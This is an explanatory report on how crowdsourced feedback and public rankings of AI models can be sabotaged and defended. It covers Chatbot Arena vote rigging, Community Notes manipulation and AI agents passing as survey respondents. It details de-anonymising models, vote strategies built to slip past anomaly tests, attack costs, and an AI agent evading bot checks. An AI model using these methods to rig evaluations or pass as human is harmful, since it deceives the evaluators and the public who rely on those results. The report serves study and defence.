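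Fleisig and colleagues ranked participants with three standard measures of reliability and removed those at the bottom. On the crowdworker survey, none of the measures identified spammers more accurately than assuming everyone was honest. On the harmful language data, two of them helped slightly, and worked best when used to remove only the lowest 2% to 4%. Removing more than about 5% generally moved the average answers away from those of the honest participants. So an organiser who knew that 15% of participants were spammers could still make the data worse by removing the bottom 15%.

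The measures failed because they treated unusual answers as a sign of spam. Most of the spammers answered much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out were more predictable than honest people, often repeating the same answer. The measures were more likely to flag people with sincere minority opinions than to flag many of the spammers. These spammers were probably trying to finish quickly, and a deliberate saboteur would have more reason to blend in.

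If the unusual answers come from a particular group, a developer can estimate a separate right answer for each group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) did this in a simulation where a fifth of the annotators belonged to a minority. As the two groups disagreed on more items, older methods recovered fewer of the minority's true opinions, while the new method recovered most of them. The new method's estimates of individual annotators' competence also had a correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for an older method.

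The method needs a lot of data for small groups, however. With a group making up 30% of annotators, it needed five labels per item to reach 92% accuracy, and with a group making up 10%, it would have needed more than fifteen. On real data, the method improved predictions of how polite people found a message but made no significant difference for offensiveness. The developer also has to know which group each person belongs to, and anonymous visitors can lie about that. A coordinated group of trolls could present itself as a minority with its own consistent views, and the pattern of labels would not show the difference.

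Dialect creates a similar problem when a filter relies on a model's judgement. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on average for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream white English, and often gave the African American Language texts lower scores. The paper did not test user filters, but a filter that used such a model to measure trust could remove sincere speakers of the dialect more often than other people.

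Removing inconsistent annotators can reduce noise, but it can also change the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings each annotator gave to differently worded prompts with the same meaning. One rating in six differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale of harm. The more inconsistent half of the annotators also rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The paper leaves open whether this filtering would produce a better model. Age, politics and other personal traits did not identify the inconsistent annotators, so an organiser could not screen them out at recruitment.

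### Feedback that a model cannot check

Public feedback is most useful when it contains information the model lacks, but a filter based on agreement with a model is likely to flag that feedback as untrustworthy. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) put errors into good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect. They then asked a model to improve each answer, with or without a simulated user's comment about the error. A strong model corrected 95.6% of the answers with the comment and 86.3% without it. A small model corrected 77.9% with the comment and 42.7% without it.

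The researchers next took the cases in which only the revision made with the comment had fixed the error, and asked another strong model which revision was better. This judge chose the correct revision 80.9% of the time for the small model's revisions, but only 54.6% of the time for the strong model's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a model was a less accurate judge on questions where it had itself needed the comment to correct the answer. They were studying how to evaluate answers and did not measure how much honest feedback a trust filter would lose, but their results suggest that the losses would include corrections the developer most needs.

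### Testers who write abuse on purpose

People who test a chatbot's safety often have to write abusive messages, so a filter that scores users by what they write will give them low trust scores. For example, a tester might send a string of insults and then correctly report that the chatbot joined in. If trust in the report is 0.9 and average trust in the tester's other messages is 0.2, the soft score with *α* at 0.5 weights the two equally and comes to 0.55. A cut-off of 0.6 would remove the report.

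Xu and colleagues asked paid raters to judge BlenderBot 3 replies on which users had already given feedback. They compared ordinary conversations with those they classed as adversarial because a classifier had flagged too many of the messages.

| What the user did with the reply | Raters called it good: ordinary conversations | Raters called it good: adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no feedback | 84.8% | 76.6% |
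| Liked it | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Marked it inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Marked it off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Marked it nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |

Users in adversarial conversations were somewhat less reliable than other users when they liked a reply or called it inappropriate, but their complaints about off-topic and nonsensical replies agreed with the raters slightly more often. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in these conversations was genuine. The raters judged as good 44% of the replies that ordinary users had marked inappropriate, so a user's disagreement with a rater is weak evidence of sabotage.

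A developer can avoid some of these losses by keeping two records for each user, one of what the person writes and one of how accurately the person labels replies. Someone who writes insults but labels replies correctly would then keep a good labelling record. The developer could also pay people to check a random sample of the feedback that the filter removed, to find out how much of it was honest.

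## How can votes be rigged in public rankings of models?

To rig a ranking of chatbots, an attacker has to work out which model wrote which answer, then cast enough votes to outweigh those of honest visitors. In simulations using real votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, both steps took few resources unless the site limited what each account could do. Arena has since added safeguards, and no attack has been publicly confirmed. Its better-documented disputes concern developers who tested many versions of a model in private, which the site allows.

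### From votes to scores

Arena's scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every chatbot has a fixed strength. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) gives the chance that a voter prefers model A, with strength *a*, to model B, with strength *b*:

P(A beats B) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

The predicted chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their strengths, as in the formula for training reward models. Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as one win for each side. Arena then converts the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess. A model with a 400-point lead wins ten times for every loss, one with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins 51.4% of the time. In 1,000 contests between two models, a 10-point lead means 514 wins against 486, so switching 14 votes from the leader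 to the other model would erase it.

A very small number of votes can decide first place. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top of the ranking. The researchers chose the most influential votes to remove, and a saboteur cannot delete other people's votes, but the result shows how small the gap between the leaders can be.

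Hostile votes affect a new model much more than an established one. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking. Suppose a model has won half of its 1,000 contests against equally strong opponents. Another 50 wins would raise its score by about 17 points. If it had 47,703 votes, as one leading model did in the simulations below, 50 more wins would add less than half a point. According to *Leaderboard Hacking*, Arena also gives old votes the same weight as new ones, so a hostile vote that gets past the filters does not lose weight over time.

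### Recognising an anonymous model

Anonymity is the main protection against vote rigging, because voters who cannot tell the models apart cannot favour one of them. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count towards the ranking.

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested whether anonymous replies can be traced to the models that wrote them. They collected replies from 22 models and trained simple classifiers, which only counted words, to tell one model's replies from all the others'. With suitable prompts, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time for most models. Using only the length of a reply, they were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The task is easier than identifying the author of an ordinary text, because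 the attacker chooses the prompt and can study each model's answers to it beforehand.

The researchers then simulated an attack on a record of 1.67 million real votes covering 129 models. They assumed the attacker recognised the target model 95% of the time, voted for it (or against it, to lower its rank), and otherwise did not vote.

| Change in rank | Votes needed | Interactions needed |
|---|---|---|
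| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th (last) to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An interaction is any prompt the attacker sends, whether or not a vote follows. If the site picks two of 129 models at random, a given model appears in about one contest in 65, which is why 3,127 votes took 206,000 interactions. A detector with a 5% error rate would also wrongly identify the target in about 10,000 contests where it was absent. The vote count seems to leave out these mistaken votes, so the number of interactions is a better measure of the attacker's effort.

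### Votes between other models

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears misses most of the contests. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that votes between two other models can also change the target's ranking, because the software fits all the scores together.

An attacker can help a target model by voting in contests between other models. If the target is just behind a rival and the attacker is shown that rival against a third model, a vote for the third model lowers the rival's score. It also raises the third model's score, which makes the target's past wins against that model count for more.

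Min and colleagues simulated vote rigging on about 1.7 million real votes. Under ideal conditions, where the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 rigged contests raised target models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in the target's own contests. In one set of tests, the target rose five or six places without appearing in any new contest. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by about one place.

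The researchers conclude that hundreds of rigged votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. This applies to small gains in rank, since the large gains in their main tests took 20,000 contests. They count every contest as a vote, so their figures are comparable with the interactions in the table above, not with the 3,127 votes. In several of the tests, the target model started in 92nd place, so the results do not show that a few hundred votes would take a model to the top.

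Rigging every contest also requires the attacker to recognise many models. Min and colleagues trained a classifier on 25 models, and it identified the right one about 80% of the time on prompts it had not seen. In a smaller but more realistic simulation, with those 25 models and about 23,000 earlier votes, the attacker had to rely on this classifier. The target model rose an average of five places when the attacker had the full voting record, and three when the attacker could see only the published scores.

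### The cost of an attack

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack by adding up three expenses:

cost = (accounts needed × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + cost of the detector

The number of accounts an attacker needs is the number of actions divided by the limit per account, rounded up. The table applies this formula to the 206,000 interactions that took the fifth-ranked model to first. The limits and the price of $1 per account are assumptions for illustration, not Arena's real figures. The researchers estimate that the detector costs at most $440, which covers collecting replies to 200 prompts at about $2.20 each.

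| Assumed defence | Accounts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit per account | 1 | $441 |
| 100 interactions per account | 2,060 | $2,500 |
| 10 interactions per account | 20,600 | $21,040 |
| 100 per account, and a new prompt every time | 2,060 | $455,260 |

The first three rows use an assumed cost of $0 per prompt. In the last row, the price of $2.20 per prompt includes training a detector for that prompt, so there is no separate $440 charge.

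On these figures, forcing attackers to use new prompts is by far the strongest defence. With only 200 prompts, an attacker would have to use each one about 1,030 times, which a site could easily notice. But the estimate of $455,260 assumes that every new prompt needs its own detector. The classifier that Min and colleagues built worked on unfamiliar prompts without retraining. An attacker who can accept being wrong a fifth of the time might have to do little more than write each new prompt.

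The estimate is also too high for attacks on a model just after its release, when its rank attracts the most attention. A new model has few votes, so an attacker would need fewer to move it. LMArena, as the site was then called, said in May 2025 that it showed new models five times as often as ordinary ones until they had 3,000 votes, so the attacker would also encounter the target more often.

### Safeguards and their price

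According to its May 2025 policy, LMArena protected its ranking by running automatic bot checks on every chat and vote, limiting daily votes from each network address, and removing prompts that turned up too often. It also delayed publishing the ranking so that staff could deal with problems by hand, and it was planning an optional login.

A required login would make it harder to create many accounts, because an attacker would need a separate email address, phone number or social media profile for each one. Most honest visitors already have these, so they could log in easily, but they would give up their anonymity. Some might stay away or ask different questions, and the ranking would then represent a different group of people. An optional login avoids this problem, but attackers can skip it, so it does little to stop them unless votes from logged-in users count for more.

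Limits on use also restrict the most active honest voters. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues suggest allowing each account about as many queries as the median user makes, which would restrict the nearly half of users who make more. In their data, 477,322 people had cast an average of 3.5 votes each. A limit per network address can also restrict honest people who share one, such as students at a university.

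Anomaly tests flag people who vote differently from everyone else. In the version that Yangsibo Huang and colleagues propose, the site calculates how probable a person's votes would be if that person had typical preferences. It then simulates many typical voters and flags the person if fewer than 1% of them produce votes as improbable as that person's. Even if every honest voter fitted the typical pattern, the test would flag about 1% of them, or roughly 4,800 of the people in that record. It would flag people with unusual tastes more often. The test also has little data on someone who has cast only three or four votes, so spreading an attack over many accounts makes the test less effective.

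The test caught simulated attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but it failed against attackers who followed the public ranking in those contests, because their votes looked normal. When Min and colleagues had their attacker cast about a fifth of its votes normally, the test's accuracy fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

They also tried removing individual votes that went against a strong favourite. Even with a strict filter, the target model rose by six or seven places. Such a filter would also discard many honest votes. If model A really wins 75% of its contests against model B, and the filter discards every vote for B, then the people who prefer B are not counted and A appears to win every contest.

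To catch attackers who copy the published ranking to look normal, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly incorrect scores. Such an attacker would copy the errors too, and a site that knows the true scores could detect this. In their simulations, adding more noise to the scores made attackers easier to catch but put more models in the wrong order, so the ranking would be less accurate for everyone who consults it. The method also conflicts with open data. LMArena promised in 2025 to release all the votes behind the public ranking so that anyone could reproduce it, and an attacker could use those votes to calculate the true scores.

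Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that the site now uses some of these methods. On 17 September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", which it described as people voting arbitrarily. In January 2026, it applied its filters for poor-quality data and leaked model names more consistently, and the rankings hardly changed. This suggests that the gaps in those filters had not distorted the rankings much, but it is little evidence about attackers who know how to pass them.

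Arena can correct some biases without removing anyone's votes. Since May 2026, it has counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into contests between two models. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Its software now estimates and subtracts both effects. Arena can do this because it knows which answer was on the left and which company made each model. It has no record of which votes were hostile, so it can't correct for them in the same way.

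### Have people tried it?

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues published their study in January 2025 with a note from Chatbot Arena saying it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its ranking. Some of the researchers run the site, and they had been working on defences since August 2024. The changelog entries from August 2025 to October 2026 report no attack either. The lack of reported attacks is fairly weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attacker would look like an ordinary voter, and a site whose business depends on its credibility has little reason to publicise a suspicion.

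At least one forum user has claimed to have used automated votes to influence the ranking and profit from bets on it. Commenters put the profit at $10,000 or $15,000. The site responded that its protections would have filtered out such votes, and the original post was taken down. Neither side offered proof that outsiders could check, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

People do bet on the ranking, however, so attackers have a real motive to rig it. Struct's *Will OpenAI have the top AI model on June 30* lists a market that settled on Chatbot Arena's scores at noon on 30 June 2025, with 2,573 traders and a volume of $548,000. No single attacker could have won that much, because volume is the total amount traded, but the whole attack cost $2,500 in the example with 100 interactions per account.

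A prediction market on Arena's text ranking will settle at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026, according to Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* (2026). Castle sells protection against bots, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but it is right that an attacker who is betting needs the false result to last only until the market settles. In June 2026, Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial plays of a song that had briefly topped its US chart, which moved the song down to fourth. By then, a betting market had paid out on first place. Nobody has proved that the plays were connected to the bets. Arena could also remove suspicious votes too late, unless it does so before the ranking appears.

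### Developers and private testing

Developers have more to gain from a high rank than most gamblers, and they can recognise their own models more easily. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues point out that a company could log everything its model writes and check each anonymous answer against the log. It could also train the model to leave a hidden mark in its text. The company would not need the $440 detector, and new prompts would not make its model harder to recognise. Nobody has shown that a developer rigged votes in this way.

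Developers have tested many versions of a model and published the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and that a few companies could do this and withdraw scores they disliked. Even if every vote is honest, the published score will be too high on average. If a company submits 27 identical copies of one model, and random variation in the votes gives each score a standard error of 10 points, the best of the 27 will average about 20 points above the model's true score.

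Arena replied that the effect is real but small. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It disputed a claim that private tests could add 100 points or more, because that figure came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores. Arena has the better argument here, but 11 points can still matter near the top of the ranking. If the site kept the 3,000 early votes and added 2,000 new ones, the score would still be almost 7 points too high.

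Variants also differ in non-random ways, and a company can pick the one voters like best. Arena sees this as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. It becomes a problem when the model voters liked is not the one customers get. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena described the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also released more than 2,000 of the contests for public inspection and added the ordinary version to the site.

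*The Leaderboard Illusion* also criticises how often the site showed different companies' models and how it retired them. The Decoder reports that models from Google and OpenAI reached sampling rates above 34%, far higher than most competitors' rates, and that 205 of 243 models were removed from the contests without public notice. A company whose models appear more often gets more examples of what voters like. The scores depend on chains of contests between models, so removing a common opponent weakens the comparison between those that remain.

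Arena answered that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for. Its rules for private tests had been public since March 2024. It also rejected an estimate that training on Arena data could improve results by 112%, because the experiment had used a fixed set of 500 questions and a language model had judged the answers instead of Arena's human voters.

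Both sides have interests in this dispute. Some of the researchers work at Cohere Labs, as Willison notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, and Cohere's models compete in the ranking. Arena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as it helped OpenAI or xAI test. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to the companies it ranks.

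The site has since changed several of its rules. Since September 2025, if a model was tested anonymously before release, the site has marked its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. In its April 2026 policy, the site promises a public list of retired models and says that its calculation corrects for showing some models more often than others. This correction should keep the scores fair on average, but companies whose models are shown more often still collect more data. A developer who offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same one.

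Developers may still test several variants in private and withdraw any they don't like. The policy does not specify how many new votes are needed to remove the preliminary label, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of an early advantage remains when the label comes off.

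## What protects a test when hostile accounts outnumber honest ones?

Organisers can get a reliable result from a mostly hostile crowd if they check a small number of items themselves and stop attackers from adding accounts without limit. Checking the items takes fairly little effort, and theorems show why it works. Limiting accounts is hard, and AI systems that can answer like people have made it harder.

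### Majority votes

Suppose 100 honest raters judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and each is right 80% of the time. On a typical reply, 80 of them vote correctly and 20 vote wrongly. If 61 liars join and all vote for the wrong answer, it wins by 81 votes to 80, although the liars make up only 38% of the raters.

The honest raters' mistakes do little damage because they are independent. One person misreads a reply, and another rushes through a different one. If the other 61 people guessed at random, about half would vote each way, and they would typically change the margin by about eight votes. The liars change it by 61 every time. The net effect of random guesses grows only with the square root of the number of guessers, so it matters less in a larger crowd, while the effect of coordinated votes grows in proportion to their number.

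If honest raters are right with probability *p*, and a fraction *f* of all raters lie together, the majority is right on a typical item only while (1 − *f*) × *p* is more than one half. So *f* must stay below 1 − 1/(2*p*). That limit is 50% if honest raters never make a mistake, 37.5% if they are right 80% of the time, and about 17% if they are right 60% of the time, which means liars need the fewest accounts on the hardest questions.

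### Finding the reliable minority

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) showed in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that organisers can do much better than a majority vote by looking for groups of raters who agree with each other, then checking each group. In the simplest version of their model, *n* raters judge *n* items, each with a true quality between 0 and 1. At least a fraction *α* of the raters are reliable, meaning they make independent errors and, on average, agree with the organisers. The others can do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. Each rater judges up to *k* randomly assigned items, and the organisers judge *k*₀ items themselves.

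The organisers want to find the best fraction *β* of the items. The theorem guarantees, with a probability of at least 99%, that they can pick a set whose average quality is at most *ε* below that of the true best set, provided that:

*k* ≥ *C*₁ / (*β* *α*³ *ε*⁴)

*k*₀ ≥ *C*₂ × log(1/(*αβε*)) / (*β* *ε*²)

The theorem does not specify the constants *C*₁ and *C*₂. Neither formula contains *n*, so a site with a million raters and a million items needs no more checks by its staff than a site with a thousand of each. The table sets both constants to 1, so only the comparisons between rows are meaningful.

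| Reliable raters (*α*) | Share of items wanted (*β*) | Tolerance (*ε*) | Ratings per person (*k*) | Organisers' own checks (*k*₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.2 | 10,000 | 150 |
| 25% | 50% | 0.2 | 80,000 | 184 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1 | 160,000 | 738 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 50,000 | 1,151 |

Halving the share of reliable raters multiplies the work for each rater by eight but adds less than a quarter to the organisers' work. The theorem requires far more ratings per person than any volunteer would give, so nobody could run a public test directly from it. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number of ratings required from each person is probably higher than necessary. The work required of the organisers is close to the minimum for any method, at least when *α* is no larger than *β*.

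The organisers' checks are necessary because hostile raters can agree with each other as closely as reliable ones do. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 raters are reliable and roughly agree on which items are good. An attacker who controls the other 800 accounts can form four more groups of 200 that copy the reliable raters' pattern of ratings but shuffle the items. The ratings alone don't show which of the five groups to believe. But 1,000 raters can't contain more than five separate groups of 200, so the organisers can judge some random items themselves and keep the group that agrees with them best. A hostile group could pass only by rating most items correctly, and then it would do little harm. The same ambiguity arose in Ilagan's method for sorting chat messages, which resolved it by assuming that most messages were safe.

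Two raters seldom judge the same items, so software can't compare them directly. The method estimates each person's missing ratings. This is possible because a table with a few large groups of like-minded raters has only a few distinct kinds of row. The method also lets each rater place only a share *β* of the items among the best. Without this limit, a spammer who praised half the items would have more influence than an honest person who praised a tenth.

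The guarantee depends on organisers assigning items at random, which many public tests don't do. It still holds if honest raters are harsher or more lenient than the organisers, as long as they rank the items in roughly the same order. If honest raters are right only 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the guaranteed limit on error grows from *ε* to 6*ε*. The organisers make their own judgements after everyone else has finished, so an attacker can't adapt to them, whereas participants may learn to recognise trusted checks prepared in advance.

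### A short list of answers

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, applied the same reasoning to many other kinds of estimate. They assume that a fraction *α* of the data is genuine and make no assumption about the rest. When *α* is one half or less, no method can always find the single right answer, because the false data might be a copy of the genuine data with every value shifted. A method can still produce a short list of answers and guarantee that at least one is close to the truth. They call this list-decodable learning.

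This works because false data that resembles the genuine data can move the answer only a little, while false data that would move it a long way forms a visible separate cluster. The organisers then use a few verified data points, roughly log(*m*) for a list of *m* answers, to choose from the list. If each check ruled out half the candidates, three checks would be enough to choose among eight.

The answer is less accurate when little of the data is genuine. When most of the data is genuine, the error in estimating an average is about *σ*, a measure of how widely the genuine values vary. When the genuine fraction, *α*, is half or less, the error can grow to about *σ*/√*α*, ignoring constants and some smaller factors. With 4% genuine data, that is five times *σ*. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that a verified sample can't fully correct for this, because even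 the best answer on an inaccurate list is inaccurate. Organisers who need precision may have to collect more verified data than the logarithm suggests.

*A Data Prism* (2017) also keeps the number of verified items constant as the dataset grows, in a setting where crowd workers each answer a random selection of yes-or-no questions. But that number depends on the share of workers who are reliable, and an attacker who can create accounts freely can make that share as small as they like.

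### One person, many accounts

Researchers who post an open survey link sometimes find that very few of the responses are genuine. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a September 2025 survey for which researchers expected about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks, but the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth, and they suspected that AI had generated most of them. If only the first 32 were genuine, *α* was 1.4%, and the method of Steinhardt and colleagues might have had to choose among more than 70 groups.

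The obvious defence is to require proof that each account belongs to a different person. Douceur showed in 2002 that organisers can achieve little this way without a trusted authority to vouch for identities. His proofs are about computers on a network, but they apply naturally to accounts on a website. He considered two ways to test whether an account is separate from the others.

One defense is to set each account a task that uses up some resource, such as a computing puzzle. An attacker with a thousand times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then run a thousand accounts. If the site doesn't test all the accounts at the same time, the attacker can run any number of them, because one computer can solve the puzzles one after another. Few websites could require all their users to solve a puzzle at the same time.

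The other is to let existing accounts vouch for new ones. If a newcomer needs *q* vouchers, an attacker who has *q* accounts can admit as many more as they like. Even an attacker with very few resources can gain extra identities if honest participants don't run their checks at the same time. Douceur concludes that, without a central authority, accounts can't reliably prove they are separate except under conditions that no large system could meet in practice.

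Many sites implicitly rely on such an authority. A limit on votes per network address depends on the organisations that hand out addresses, and a phone check depends on phone companies. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls trusted certification the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but adds that Douceur gave no method for ensuring one certificate per person. In practice, somebody has to check people manually or in person, and the authority must find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

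### Influence that accounts have to earn

An organiser who can't prevent fake accounts can limit the damage each one does. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, by Resnick and Sami, summarises the influence limiter, a method they published in 2007 for websites that predict which items a person will like. The method needs no assumption about what share of the raters are honest.

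Each time someone rates an item, the system records how much the rating changed its prediction for a particular user, the target. When the target later rates the same item, the system calculates whether the earlier rating made the prediction better or worse. Raters gain credit for improvements and lose it for harm. The system scales down each new rating so that it can do no more harm than the rater's credit plus a small starting allowance, *c*/*n*. An attacker with *n* fake accounts can therefore do total net damage of at most *c*. If *c* is 1 and *n* is 1,000, each account starts with an allowance of 0.001.

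An attacker has to rate accurately to gain influence, which helps the organisers. But an account that has been right about hundreds of easy items can then mislead the system about one that matters, because the limit applies to net damage over all items. The method also counts only the immediate harm from a rating, and misses any harm done by making later predictions worse. Finally, it depends on an honest target. In a test of an AI system, the organisers would probably have to act as the target by judging a sample of the items themselves.

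To provide this protection, the system ignores most of what honest newcomers submit until they have built up credit. Resnick and Sami first proved that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(*n*/*c*). In 2008, they proved that any method with the same protection must lose about that much in the worst case. A system can't restrict random guessers without also restricting informed newcomers, because the two look alike until they have rated many items.

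The loss grows logarithmically with the number of fake accounts, so regular contributors lose fairly little from extra protection. With *c* at 1, protecting against a million fake accounts instead of a thousand only doubles the loss. But protecting against an unlimited number would mean ignoring everyone. Even a modest loss may be too much for a site like Chatbot Arena, where people cast 3.5 votes on average, so many honest voters would leave before their votes counted for much.

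### Agreement across opposed groups

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, uses people's past disagreements to decide whose agreement counts as evidence. Contributors write short notes on misleading posts, and others rate them. X originally published notes that a majority found helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that X replaced majority rule in March 2022 with a method based on support from people with different points of view.

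Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the core of the method, which predicts the rating that user *u* will give to note *n*:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The average over all ratings is *μ*, and *i*ᵤ measures how generous the user is. The viewpoints of the user and the note are *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, which usually correspond to political leaning. Their product is positive when the user and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's helpfulness after allowing for everyone's viewpoint is *i*ₙ. The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty that pulls them towards zero. X normally publishes a note only if *i*ₙ is above 0.40.

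For example, suppose 1,000 people with a viewpoint of −0.5 rate a note helpful, and 100 people with a viewpoint of +0.5 rate it not helpful. A majority vote would publish the note with 91% support. If we ignore the penalty, the formula in effect draws a straight line through the two groups' average ratings, 1 and 0, and takes the line's value at a neutral viewpoint, which is 0.5. If *μ* and *i*ᵤ add up to 0.2, then *i*ₙ is 0.3 and the note stays hidden. Another 1,000 supporters with the same viewpoint would not change that result. If half of the smaller group also found the note helpful, *i*ₙ would be 0.55 and X would publish it.

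An attacker therefore needs accounts that appear to disagree. The software infers viewpoints from past ratings, so an attacker can first build suitable histories and then have all the accounts support the same note. Selvam and colleagues simulated this on real data from X. They gave 100 accounts histories of 100 ratings each, and the software placed the accounts at viewpoints between about −0.4 and 0.4. Accounts in that range would have needed fewer than ten extra ratings to lift 7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The study's headline figure is 10.7%, which assumes that attackers can reach more extreme viewpoints. Among all notes below the threshold, the figures were 27% and 32% respectively. No note with a score below −0.05 could be promoted with so few ratings.

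The study estimates that promoting one note with ten accounts would cost about $30.50, nearly all of it for phone numbers at $3 each. It also found a flaw in the formula. If all the existing raters are on one side, a "not helpful" rating from someone further out on that side can raise the note's score, because the rating tilts the line and so raises it at the centre.

These figures cover only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. Published notes also attract more ratings, which may push a bad note back below the threshold. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes, so they had good access to the system but also a stake in how secure it looks.

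Their work led X to add a defence similar to the random assignment in the theorem by Steinhardt and colleagues. X asks a sample of contributors to rate a note, recalculates the score from those ratings alone, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. If X asked 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts to get enough of them into the sample, which would raise the estimated cost to roughly $3,000. Honest contributors can still rate whatever they like.

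Attackers may find it easier to hide a good note than to publish a bad one, because opposition from one side can be enough to block a note. In simulations for *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters who made up about 20% of all raters suppressed every note of the kind they targeted, while other notes were unaffected. The method is also slow to approve notes. In the data that Selvam and colleagues used, only 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had reached "helpful" status, while 88% still needed more ratings.

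*Needs More Ratings* (2026) notes that nobody has worked out formally what this kind of ranking guarantees, so researchers have to find its weaknesses by experiment. The ranking works on X because one political divide explains much of the disagreement there, but people judging whether a chatbot's reply is helpful may not divide so neatly. In such a test, an honest minority with specialist knowledge would also struggle to get its view accepted.

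### AI systems as participants

All these defences become weaker if one person can cheaply run thousands of convincing participants. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, 2025), Westwood tested whether an AI agent could pass as a human survey respondent. The agent used OpenAI's o4-mini with a prompt of about 500 words and a randomly drawn age, sex, race, education, income, state and party. It remembered its earlier answers, so when it posed as an 88-year-old grandmother, for example, it reported spending no time at her children's sports matches.

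Westwood ran most tests 300 times, each time with a new identity. On 20 questions designed to catch inattentive people or bots, the agent made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. Adding one instruction to favour the Republicans raised the share of its answers choosing the Republican candidate for president in 2028 from 38% to 97%, but the agent still reported its assigned party.

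Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. He calculated that 10 to 52 false respondents, at most about 3% of an average sample, would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. These polls were close, and he did not put any false respondents into a real one. To save time, he generated most of the agent's answers without the part that imitates human typing and mouse movements. The 99.8% therefore shows that the answers were convincing, but it is weak evidence of whether a survey company would have noticed how the agent entered them.

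Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey from a link is much easier than staying undetected in a survey company's panel. An agent in a panel would need a believable account history, and the company could compare its device and behaviour across many surveys. PNAS rejected the reply. One of its authors works for Prolific, a company that sells access to survey participants, and another used to advise Prolific, but the distinction is fair.

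Later studies suggest that the problem varies greatly between companies. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave a survey to 211 people in person to see how often real people failed tests for AI. Only 2.4% failed any of the five best tests. Online, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The Prolific share was not significantly different from the in-person share. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up or pasted their answers.

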